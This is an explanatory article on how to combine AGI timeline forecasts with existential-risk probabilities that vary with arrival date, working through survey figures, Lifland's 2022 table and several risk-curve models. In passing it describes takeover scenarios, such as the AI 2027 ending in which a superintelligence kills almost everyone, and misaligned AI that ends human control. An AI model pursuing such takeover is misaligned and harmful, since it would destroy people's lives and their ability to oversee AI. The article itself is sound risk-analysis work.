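# Combining AI timeline forecasts with catastrophe probabilities that depend on the arrival date

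## What numbers are being combined?

AI forecasters publish probabilities for when AI will be able to do most or all of the work that humans do, and for whether such AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. Most of them call AI with this ability artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some call it transformative AI. McAleese (2022) stated in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that the existential risk from superintelligent AI this century depends on how likely people are to create it this century and how likely a catastrophe is to follow.

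Published figures rarely come in a form that fits this scheme. The estimates McAleese collected include the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median date of 2040 for transformative AI. Separately, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, gave a 15% chance of catastrophe on the condition that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying Ord's 10% by the chance of AGI this century would count that chance twice, because his figure already allows for the possibility that AGI does not come. Multiplying the Future Fund's 15% by Cotra's 50% would mix two dates, because the 15% assumes arrival by 2070 while the 50% is the chance of arrival by 2040. Avoiding such errors requires knowing exactly which event each probability refers to.

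### The basic terms

An arrival distribution is one forecaster's set of probabilities for the date of AGI. F(t) is the probability that AGI arrives by date t. The density f(t) is the probability per year around t, and adding up f over all dates before t gives F(t). A forecaster with F(2040) = 50% and F(2050) = 65% gives a 15% probability that AGI arrives in the decade between. If F levels off at 90%, the remaining 10% is the probability that AGI never arrives. "AGI by 2040" usually means that 2040 is the median, the date at which F reaches 50%. A forecaster who gives more than half the probability to no arrival has no median date.

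Surveys give only a few points on this curve. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks some respondents for the probability at a given year and others for the year that matches a given probability.

The risk curve, p(t), is the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe given that AGI arrives at date t. A forecaster who sets p(2030) = 20% and p(2060) = 5% thinks AGI arriving in 2030 would be four times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as AGI arriving in 2060. McAleese sketched such a curve for superintelligence, starting at 50% for a system created in 2022 and falling by about one percentage point with each further year of AI safety research. He called both numbers very uncertain.

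Every point on a risk curve is a conditional probability, which is the chance of one event assuming that another happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and a 60% chance that it arrives by then. The probability that both happen is 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%. Someone who thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly impossible could give the same 15%, but their joint probability would be close to zero. The overall risk is an unconditional probability, which assumes neither event, so it covers every arrival date and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

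An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it more exactly as the permanent loss of continued human existence, sufficient civilizational capacity, or meaningful human agency. Forecasters use different definitions. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", whereas Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives his probability that "we all die". Some definitions also limit the cause. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked only about catastrophes due to loss of control over an AGI system, which excludes catastrophes people cause by using an obedient system as a weapon.

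"Catastrophic" can mean something far smaller than existential catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Such outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these percentages don't belong in a calculation of existential risk.

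### Four types of risk statement

Statements about existential risk from AI take four main forms. In the table, the horizon H is the date by which the catastrophe itself must happen to count, and the lag is the time between the arrival of AGI and the catastrophe.

| Type of statement | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by a date | "10% by 2100" | The horizon H | How much of the figure comes from the chance of arrival and how much from the danger after arrival; any catastrophe after H |
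| Catastrophe given AGI by a date, q(D) | "15% given AGI by 2070" | The latest arrival date D | The chance of arrival by D; which years before D carry the weight; the risk from later arrivals; often the lag |
| Catastrophe given AGI at any time | "12% if AGI ever arrives" | That AGI arrives | The probability of no arrival; which arrival years carry the weight |
| Catastrophe given AGI in a particular year, p(t) | "20% given AGI in 2035" | The arrival year | How likely that year is; the risk in every other year; often the lag |

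In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. His estimate is a probability of catastrophe by a given date, as is Joe Carlsmith's 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. A 2014 expert survey in McAleese's collection covers AGI arriving at any time. Respondents gave, on average, an 18% chance that human-level machine intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. McAleese's own 50% applies to a single year, 2022, because he asked how likely a catastrophe would be if someone created a superintelligence "today".

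Schukraft and Favaloro announced an essay contest for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on two questions. The first was the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, and the second was the probability of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. An entrant who answered 50% and 10% could not multiply them to get a 5% risk from AGI by 2043, because the 10% is an average that includes arrivals between 2043 and 2070, which may be safer or more dangerous than earlier ones. The 5% would not be the risk from AGI by 2070 either, because the 50% excludes arrivals after 2043. The second question also sets no deadline for the catastrophe, so one in 2150 that resulted from AGI in 2060 would count.

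Some of the most quoted figures have no date and no condition. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without saying by when. The AI Impacts question is undated too. Such figures are best read as overall risks, meaning the chance of catastrophe at any future date. One person could therefore hold both Irving's 50% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" if they thought most of the danger lay more than a decade away. A third figure from the same weeks has a different kind of condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An unconditional figure would also require his probability that neither occurs and his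 estimate of the risk if either does.

Undated figures are also hard to interpret when they change. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In the next round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Between the two rounds, the respondents' median date for machines that can do every task moved from 2047 to 2042. The two median probabilities alone don't show why the estimate rose. Respondents may have come to think advanced AI more dangerous whenever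 it arrives. They may instead have given more weight to early arrival and think early arrival worse, or have become more confident that it will arrive at all. A change in who answered could also account for some of the increase.

### Arrival forecasts in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 span decades, in large part because forecasters mean different things by arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Conditional on AGI arriving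 before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that somebody could build counts even if nobody sells it. According to Portfolio, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. HLMI includes physical work, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out, so one would expect HLMI to come later. Its median date is earlier, even though the answers are more than a year older. The two groups of respondents may hold different views, or the details of a definition may affect answers less than intended.

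Wording can shift the answers. In the latest round, AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation could be automated. Their median answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI, and Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. In the 2023 round, the gap was about 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this gap as evidence of framing effects, but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts did not use that definition, which is much weaker and comes from the 2014 survey.

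The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The median forecast for HLMI in one of its surveys was 2030. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses yet another definition of HLMI, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The group's own forecasters start from an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. One of the three forecasters in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) gave a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which the forecaster lowered. Another, Eli Lifland, had moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the group's April revision, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline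 Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group reserves "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it expects after the Automated Coder.

These dates also assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down, as the forecasters made explicit in August. Their curve is therefore F(t) given no slowdown. An unconditional arrival distribution also requires a probability of slowdown and a second, later curve for the case where a slowdown happens.

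Views at this end of the range change quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that Lifland and the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. In response to a further update from the group, the blogger Zvi put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, which is lower than the group's figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI usage inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. His evidence is relevant to the extrapolation behind the shortest dates but doesn't help much in judging whether AGI will come in 2035 or 2060.

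An older forecast that still circulates comes from Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' forecasts, which gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041 when McAleese wrote in August 2022. By contrast, Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already exists. The poll was small, and its definition of AGI required only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

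Combining a risk curve with an arrival distribution therefore makes sense only if both refer to the same milestone. Irving's 50% and McAleese's curve concern AI that is smarter than humans, while many timelines forecast only human-level AI. In the 2014 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Applying a risk for superintelligence to a date for human-level AI may therefore mean using an arrival date that is decades too early.

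### Reading one forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how to turn a published forecast into points on F(t). The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Given that, the median expert's dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Multiplying by 0.80 removes the condition:

| Date | Chance by then, given AGI before 2100 | Unconditional chance by then, F(t) |
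|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's "median of 2050" corresponds to about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Linear interpolation between the points for 2050 and 2065 suggests that F(t) reaches 50% only around 2057. If the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2050 is 15%, the correct product is 6%, but a reader who took the chance of arrival to be 50% would get 7.5%. The remaining 20% includes arrival in the twenty-second century, so it is not the probability that AGI never comes.

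Even the 40% is approximate. The institute asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after the first system meets the definition. Also, the 80% and the year 2050 are each medians across people, and multiplying two medians generally doesn't give the median of the individual products. For example, three panelists might give 60%, 80% and 95% for AGI before 2100 and, on that condition, 50%, 30% and 90% for AGI by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' unconditional chances for 2050 are 30%, 24% and 85.5%, with a median of 30%. If the conditional answers were instead 30%, 90% and 50%, in the same order of panelists, the median would be 47.5%. Calculating the panel's actual median for 2050 would require each person's pair of answers.

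## How is an overall risk computed from an arrival distribution?

The overall risk is the average of the risks for each possible arrival date, weighted by the probability of that date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030, a 40% chance of arriving in 2060 and a 20% chance of never arriving. The forecaster also puts the probability that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe at 20% if it arrives in 2030 and 5% if it arrives in 2060. The overall risk is then 0.40 × 20% + 0.40 × 5% + 0.20 × 0% = 10%.

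The median arrival date in this example is 2060, and the risk if AI arrives then is 5%. Using 5% as the overall risk would understate it by half, because that leaves out the 40% chance of an earlier and more dangerous arrival.

### From a sum to an integral

The calculation uses the law of total probability. If exactly one of several events must happen, the probability of an outcome is found by multiplying each event's probability by the chance of the outcome given that event, and adding the results. Here the events are arrival in each of several date ranges, plus no arrival. With k date ranges, the overall risk R is

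R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ + n·p₀

In this formula, w₁ is the probability that AGI arrives in the first range and p₁ is the risk given that it does, and so on up to range k. The probability of no arrival is n, and w₁ to wₖ and n must add up to 100%. The probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe in a future without AGI is p₀. Setting p₀ to zero removes the last term, but this assumes that only AGI could cause such a catastrophe. If a weaker AI system helped someone release a pandemic that destroyed civilization, AGI would never arrive, but the catastrophe would still count toward the overall risk.

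Each risk in the sum is an average over its date range, which can be hard to judge when the range is wide. Suppose the risk falls steadily from 60% for arrival in 2040 to 40% for arrival in 2060. The average is 50% if arrival is equally likely throughout the range. A forecaster who puts most of the range's probability in the early 2040s should use a figure close to 60%.

Narrower ranges reduce this problem, and an integral is the result of making them as narrow as possible. Since f(t) is a probability per year, the probability that AGI arrives in a very short interval of length dt around date t is f(t) dt. Multiplying by the risk for that date, p(t), gives the interval's contribution. Adding the contributions from the present onward gives

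R = ∫ f(t) p(t) dt

For example, if AGI is certain to arrive between 2030 and 2070 and equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, f(t) is 1/40, or 2.5% per year. If the risk is 20% whatever the arrival date, each year contributes 2.5% × 20% = 0.5 percentage points, and the 40 years add up to an overall risk of 20%.

The integral can omit the term for no arrival if p₀ is zero. Over all dates, f(t) integrates to 1 − n, the probability that AGI ever arrives, so dividing R by 1 − n gives the risk if AGI arrives. In the example with arrival in 2030 or 2060, that risk is 10% / 0.80 = 12.5%.

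### Lifland's 2022 forecast

Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, published a calculation of this kind that September and invited others to add their own forecasts. Earlier surveys had asked about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI or about timelines. As far as he knew, none had asked how the risk varies with the arrival date, which he considered extremely important for understanding AI risk and for choosing between ways to reduce it. His own answer, which he posted as elifland and labeled "exploratory", divided the future into five ranges:

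| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival then | Risk given arrival then | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The range after 2060 contributes the most to the overall risk because it has the largest probability, even though its risk is the lowest. Arrival before 2030 has the highest risks but contributes less than 5.5 percentage points.

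Lifland based the decline in risk on the ways he thought humanity might succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is fairly easy and common-sense safety efforts are enough. He gave a 20% chance that humanity succeeds mostly through hard technical work, probably with weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones. He gave another 20% to success in which governance and coordination also slow development, leaving time to study systems that are useful but not yet very dangerous.

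He expected the arrival date to matter little if alignment is easy. If success depends mostly on technical work, a later arrival gives researchers more time and lets the field of AI safety grow, but it may not give them more time with the powerful systems they most need to study. If coordination is essential, he was unsure whether a later arrival would help. The leading developers might be less concerned about alignment by then, but a longer wait would probably bring more "warning shots", smaller incidents that alert people to the danger. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount" and translated this view very roughly into the five risks.

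Lifland noted that the total of 50.45% agreed with his direct guess of about 50%. This agreement is only weak evidence that either estimate is accurate. With the risks he chose, any weights that add up to 100% would have given a total between 45% and 65%, and a person who already has 50% in mind is likely to choose risks near it. The decimals mean little because he chose the risks in steps of five percentage points.

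The forecast is now out of date. AGI did not arrive before 2025, so an updated table would drop the first row and divide the other weights by 0.99, but this only changes the total to 50.3%. The larger change is that Lifland now expects AGI much earlier. His 2022 table gives 37% for arrival by 2040 and 62% by 2060, which implies a median of about 2050 if arrival is spread evenly between those years. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he put his median at 2035 and said it might soon be 2034, though he was using his group's definition of AGI and his 2022 post gave no definition. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its forecasters' medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, and in August the project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

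Lifland also told AXRP that he put the chance of misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, because keeping them alive would take very little of the AI's resources. This figure cannot replace his 50% from 2022, because it is conditional on AI being misaligned and counts only extinction. The 2022 figure covers every kind of AI-caused existential catastrophe and accounts for the chance that people solve alignment.

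### The probability of no arrival

Lifland's weights add up to 100%, so his table has no row for a future in which nobody builds AGI. He may have thought AGI was certain to arrive eventually, or included "never" in the range after 2060. In the second case, the calculation applies a 45% risk to some futures without AGI.

If half of the probability in the last row were assigned to "never", the row's contribution would fall from 17.10% to 8.55%, and the overall risk would fall to about 42%. If all of it were assigned to "never", the overall risk would be about 33%. Each percentage point moved from "after 2060" to "never" reduces the overall risk by 0.45 percentage points.

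Moving half of the last row to "never" would raise the risk given that AGI arrives, because the removed cases come from the range with the lowest risk. The chance of arrival would be 81%, and the risk given arrival would be 41.9% / 0.81 = 51.7%, compared with 50.45% in the original table. Someone who becomes more doubtful about AGI in the distant future can therefore lower their estimate of the overall risk while raising their estimate of the risk given arrival.

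A related mistake can occur when survey dates are conditional on AGI arriving by a certain year. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, which has an 80% chance. Using the distribution of those dates as f(t) without first multiplying it by 0.80 gives the risk given AGI before 2100. If that risk were 15%, arrivals before 2100 would contribute 0.80 × 15% = 12% to the overall risk.

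The other 20% covers both arrival after 2099 and no arrival. If AGI arriving after 2099 would carry a 5% risk, this 20% could add between 0 and 1 percentage point to the overall risk. If the later risk were also 15%, it could add up to 3 points. The split between these outcomes therefore matters more if the forecaster expects very late arrivals to be more dangerous.

### Adding a horizon and a lag

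The overall risk as defined so far counts catastrophes at any future date, but many published figures count only those that happen by a horizon H, such as 2070 or 2100. For example, AGI that arrives in 2068 might cause a catastrophe in 2075, which would count toward the overall risk but not toward the risk by 2070.

Calculating the risk by H requires a probability distribution for the lag between arrival and catastrophe. Let G(x) be the probability that the lag is at most x years, given that a catastrophe does follow. AGI that arrives at date t leaves H − t years before the horizon, so the probability of a catastrophe by H is

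R(H) = ∫ f(t) p(t) G(H − t) dt

where the integral runs from the present to H. Here p(t) must include catastrophes at any time after arrival. If a forecaster's p(t) already excludes those after H, multiplying by G would remove them twice.

In the earlier example, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2070, and the risk is 20% for every date. Suppose the lag follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 years. In this distribution, a catastrophe that has not yet happened is equally likely to happen in each coming year, however long ago AGI arrived, and G(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10). The probability of a catastrophe by 2070 is then

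R(2070) = 0.20 × (1/40) × [40 − 10 × (1 − e^(−4))] ≈ 15.1%

The number 40 in the square brackets is the length of the arrival period in years. The amount subtracted from it, about 9.8 years, is the reduction due to catastrophes that happen after 2070. Most of the reduction comes from late arrivals:

| AGI arrives | Contribution with no horizon | Share of those catastrophes that happen by 2070 | Contribution by 2070 |
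|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–2040 | 5% | 97% | 4.84% |
| 2040–2050 | 5% | 91% | 4.57% |
| 2050–2060 | 5% | 77% | 3.84% |
| 2060–2070 | 5% | 37% | 1.84% |
| Total | 20% | 75% | 15.09% |

The result depends on the average lag. The risk by 2070 would be 19% with an average lag of 2 years and about 9% with an average of 30 years. The result also depends on the horizon. With the original 10-year average, the same beliefs give a risk of 0.7% by 2036, 15% by 2070 and almost 20% by 2100.

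The horizon lowers the risk by roughly the yearly contribution to the risk just before H multiplied by the average lag. In the example, this is 0.5 percentage points per year × 10 years = 5 points, close to the exact reduction of 4.9. The approximation works when f(t) and p(t) change little over the last few decades before H. For someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s, the yearly contribution just before 2070 is small, so the lag hardly affects the risk by 2070 unless they think it could last for decades.

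Lifland's 2022 forecast set no deadline for the catastrophe, so his figures give a 33% probability that AGI arrives before 2060 and causes a catastrophe at any time after it arrives. The probability of a catastrophe by 2060 is also 33% only if all of those catastrophes happen before 2060. If some happen later, the probability is lower, but his table doesn't show how much lower.

The length of the lag also depends on which event counts as the catastrophe. In the ending of *AI 2027* that its team considered more likely, superintelligence exists by December 2027 and kills almost everyone in 2030, after building the factories, robots and power plants it needs to survive without people. Lifland told AXRP that the team did not feel strongly about the exact delay, but he placed the point of no return in late 2027. With a horizon at the end of 2029, this scenario counts as a catastrophe if the term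 means permanent loss of human control, but not if it means extinction. A forecaster who switches definitions needs to change p(t) as well as the lag, because AI could permanently take control without killing everyone.

G also depends on which milestone starts the lag. If f(t) describes the arrival of the Automated Coder and only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, G must include the time between the two. Lifland's median for that time was two years, but he gave roughly a one-in-five chance that it would be more than ten.

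Adding a median lag to a median arrival date does not generally give the median date of the later event. At the time of the interview, Lifland's medians were 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. He explained that this happens when one adds two distributions with long tails, which give substantial probability to very long waits.

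The median catastrophe date can differ from the median arrival date plus the median lag. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2060, and the lag from arrival to catastrophe is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 10 years whatever the arrival date. The median arrival date is 2035 and the median lag is 1 year, which add up to 2036, but the median catastrophe date across the nine equally likely combinations is 2040.

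The lag may also depend on the arrival date. Lifland expects a faster advance to superintelligence if coding automation comes early, because early automation would be evidence that large gains in AI take relatively little computing power and research. If the lag varies in this way, the formula needs a separate G for each arrival date. If the average lag in the example were 5 years for arrivals before 2050 and 15 years for later ones, the risk by 2070 would be 14.4% instead of 15.1%. The change is small because nearly all catastrophes that follow arrivals before 2050 happen by 2070 in either case.

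### What the arrival distribution must allow for

In these formulas, f(t) has to describe when AGI will actually arrive, given everything that could delay or prevent it. In August 2026, AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates leave out slowdowns. Its earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the group found that some of its forecasters had explicitly left them out. The difference between its older and newer medians may therefore combine a change in beliefs with a change in what some forecasters were estimating.

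One forecaster's 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 applies only if nothing slows progress. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, which would reduce the 60% to 20%. The unconditional probability by that date is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The two cases may also need different risk curves, since a policy that delays AI could change how dangerous it is when it arrives.

A nuclear war, pandemic or other catastrophe could also prevent AGI from arriving, and a forecaster who considers only when researchers will solve the remaining technical problems would miss this possibility. Suppose a technical forecast treats AGI as certain to arrive eventually, with a 20% risk of AI catastrophe whatever the arrival date, but there is a 5% chance that an unrelated catastrophe permanently ends AI development first. The arrival distribution should then add up to 95%, and the overall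 risk from AI is 20% of that, or 19%. If the unrelated catastrophe would only interrupt development for a few decades, the 5% should instead be added to later arrival dates and multiplied by the risk the forecaster assigns to those dates.

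## How might the risk change with the arrival date, and how much does that matter?

A forecaster's timelines affect their estimate of the risk given AGI arrival only if some arrival dates are more dangerous than others. If the risk is 20% for every date, a forecaster whose median moves from 2050 to 2035 still estimates a 20% risk given arrival. If the risk falls from 40% for arrival in 2030 to 5% for arrival in 2060, the same shift could raise the estimate by many percentage points.

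Lifland's 2022 curve is nearly flat, falling only from 65% to 45%. He chose each of its five values directly, while other writers have started from assumptions about how safety work progresses. Four models published between 2022 and 2026 give or imply curves with very different shapes.

### Four models of the risk curve

The simplest model is the straight line that McAleese sketched. If y is the number of years from 2022 to arrival, then

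p = 50% − 1% × y

until the risk reaches zero in 2072. He chose 50% as a value between two others. Ord's 10% seemed too low for a system created in 2022, because Ord expected people to put a lot of work into safety first. A figure of 90% or more seemed right only for a world where nobody had done any alignment research. The slope of one point per year is equivalent to assuming that alignment takes about 50 years to solve.

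McAleese considered several reasons why the risk might not fall in a straight line. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first, which would make the risk fall quickly and then slowly. The opposite would happen if the number of researchers grew, or if their work became more relevant once AGI was close and its design was clearer. He guessed that these effects roughly cancel out, and added that the average rate of progress is linear even if progress itself is not. But an average rate determines only the total change, not the risk at each point along the way. A risk that falls from 50% to zero over 50 years could be 40% or 5% at the halfway point, where his line gives 25%.

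Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumed instead that safety work removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year. If a is the initial risk and c is the proportion removed per year, the risk after y years is

p = a(1 − c)^y

This is the same as a·e^(−ry), with r = −ln(1 − c). An initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% per year drops by 5 percentage points in the first year, to 45%. By year 20 it is about 6%, and the next year's work removes only 0.6 points. Each year of work therefore removes less risk than the year before, and the risk never reaches zero.

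Bostrom, a philosopher, wanted to know when people alive today should prefer superintelligence to be launched, so he calculated results for many curves, with initial risks from 1% to 99% and annual reductions in risk from zero to 99%. He labeled a 10% annual reduction "moderate". Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), used the same kind of curve, also with 10% per year as an example. Neither writer derived the 10% from data.

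An S-shaped curve allows for slow progress at the beginning as well as at the end. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled a funder who pays for safety research and for influence over AI developers. Together, the accumulated research and influence determine a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the probability of success is

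Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the level at which success has a 50% chance and b sets how steep the curve is. If success means avoiding an existential catastrophe, the risk is 1 − Q. At low preparedness, extra work achieves little because too much remains unsolved. Its effect is largest around S₀ and shrinks again once success is likely.

Cook guessed that the chance of success would be 10% if AGI arrived in 2022, and that b is 0.15. With these values, preparedness has to rise by about 14.6 units to reach S₀. Under the simplifying assumption that it rises by one unit per year, the risk would fall from 90% to 67% after 10 years, 31% after 20 and 9% after 30. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more".

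The 90% is Cook's estimate of the danger from AGI arriving in 2022 in worlds where the outcome depends on what people do. He asked users to enter their numbers for these worlds only, excluding those in which AGI certainly goes well or certainly goes badly. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to AGI certainly going well, 20% to it certainly going badly, and 50% to the outcome depending on what people do. The overall risk for arrival in 2022 is then 20% + 0.50 × 90% = 65%, and the risk for later arrival can never fall below 20%, however long people have to prepare.

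Cook and Corlouer then multiplied Q by the probability of arrival at each date and integrated over all dates, much as in the overall risk calculation. They also reduced the weight of later successes by 2% per year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes that could happen first, so subtracting their result from one does not give the risk from AI. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2100 and certain to go well, their formula would give 21%. Subtracting that from one gives 79%, but the AI risk would be zero.

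The fourth curve comes from a race between AGI and a plan to make it safe. The blogger TsviBT, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), calculated how much risk people avoid by starting such a plan earlier. The calculation assumes that AGI causes a catastrophe if it arrives before the plan is finished and not otherwise. If the plan takes X years, this implies a risk curve of

p = P(X > y)

which is the probability that the plan is still unfinished after y years.

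TsviBT's example is a plan to increase some people's intelligence and have them solve alignment. They cannot finish in the first 20 years after the method becomes available. They must then complete ten consecutive stages of research, which take two years each on average, so the whole plan takes 40 years on average. The risk is 100% if AI arrives in the first 20 years, 97% if it arrives after 30 years, 46% after 40 and 7% after 50.

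TsviBT set the risk without the plan to 100% to simplify the calculation and said that readers should scale the results down. If AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe without the plan, and the finished plan works in three cases out of four, the curve starts at 60% and levels off at 15%. The formula also treats AGI's arrival date and the plan's progress as independent. If AI tools speed up both, AGI will tend to arrive early in the futures where the plan also finishes early. An early arrival would then be less dangerous than the formula implies, and the curve would be flatter.

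The table shows the four curves with the values above:

| Years until AGI arrives | Straight line | Constant proportion, 10% per year | S-shaped | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 67% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 6% | 31% | 100% |
| 30 | 20% | 2% | 9% | 97% |
| 40 | 10% | 0.7% | 2% | 46% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7% |

The S-shaped and race curves start higher partly because they leave out the possibility that AGI goes well regardless of what people do. Even so, the straight line and the constant-proportion curve start at the same 50% but differ by a factor of five after 20 years.

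### Is a later arrival safer?

The main argument that a later arrival is safer is that researchers would have more time to solve alignment. One reply is that a year of research long before AGI is worth less than a year close to it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before AGI, because researchers don't yet know how it will be built. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with alignment research.

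In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 5% per year until AGI is available. It then falls at a rate of 70% per year for about four months and 25% per year for another year. These 1.3 years of work remove 48% of the risk that remained when AGI became available. The same reduction would take almost 13 years at the earlier rate. If he is right, the time between having AGI and deploying it widely could matter more than the arrival date. A late arrival might still help if progress is slow just before AGI, because researchers would have more years with systems that are almost AGI.

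A longer wait also gives the alignment field time to grow. More researchers can work on separate problems at once, and McAleese expects a larger field to have more exceptional people, although output per researcher may fall. Over several decades, genetic engineering might produce far more intelligent researchers. They would speed up AI development too, but he thinks alignment might benefit more because it requires foresight, whereas AI developers can rely on trial and error.

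A larger field helps less if the work has to happen in sequence. In TsviBT's example, twice as many people might not finish any sooner, because each stage depends on the one before. Cook and Corlouer's model has an input for whether existing research makes further research easier or harder. Cook set it to zero because he was unsure which effect is stronger.

Governments and other institutions may also be better prepared if advanced AI arrives later. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from the research organization Forethought, considers a future in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2035. By then, AI at least as capable as today's would have been spreading through the economy and society for a decade, and governments could have learned a lot about regulating it.

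But different developers might be leading by then. Forethought sees a substantial possibility that China will be ahead, especially if it can make its own chips, and thinks other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading American companies. People who spent years building influence with current developers could lose much of it. Cook assumed that half of this influence disappears within about 2.8 years, and that influence will eventually cost 50 times as much as it did in 2015. Under these assumptions, preparedness can fall if funders spend too little, and a later arrival would then be more dangerous.

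The best-known argument against waiting is that it could create a surplus of hardware, often called a hardware overhang. If chips keep getting cheaper while nobody knows how to build AGI, many groups will be able to afford to build it once someone finds out. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence. McAleese expects that small teams would have fewer safety staff and that having more competitors would make coordination harder.

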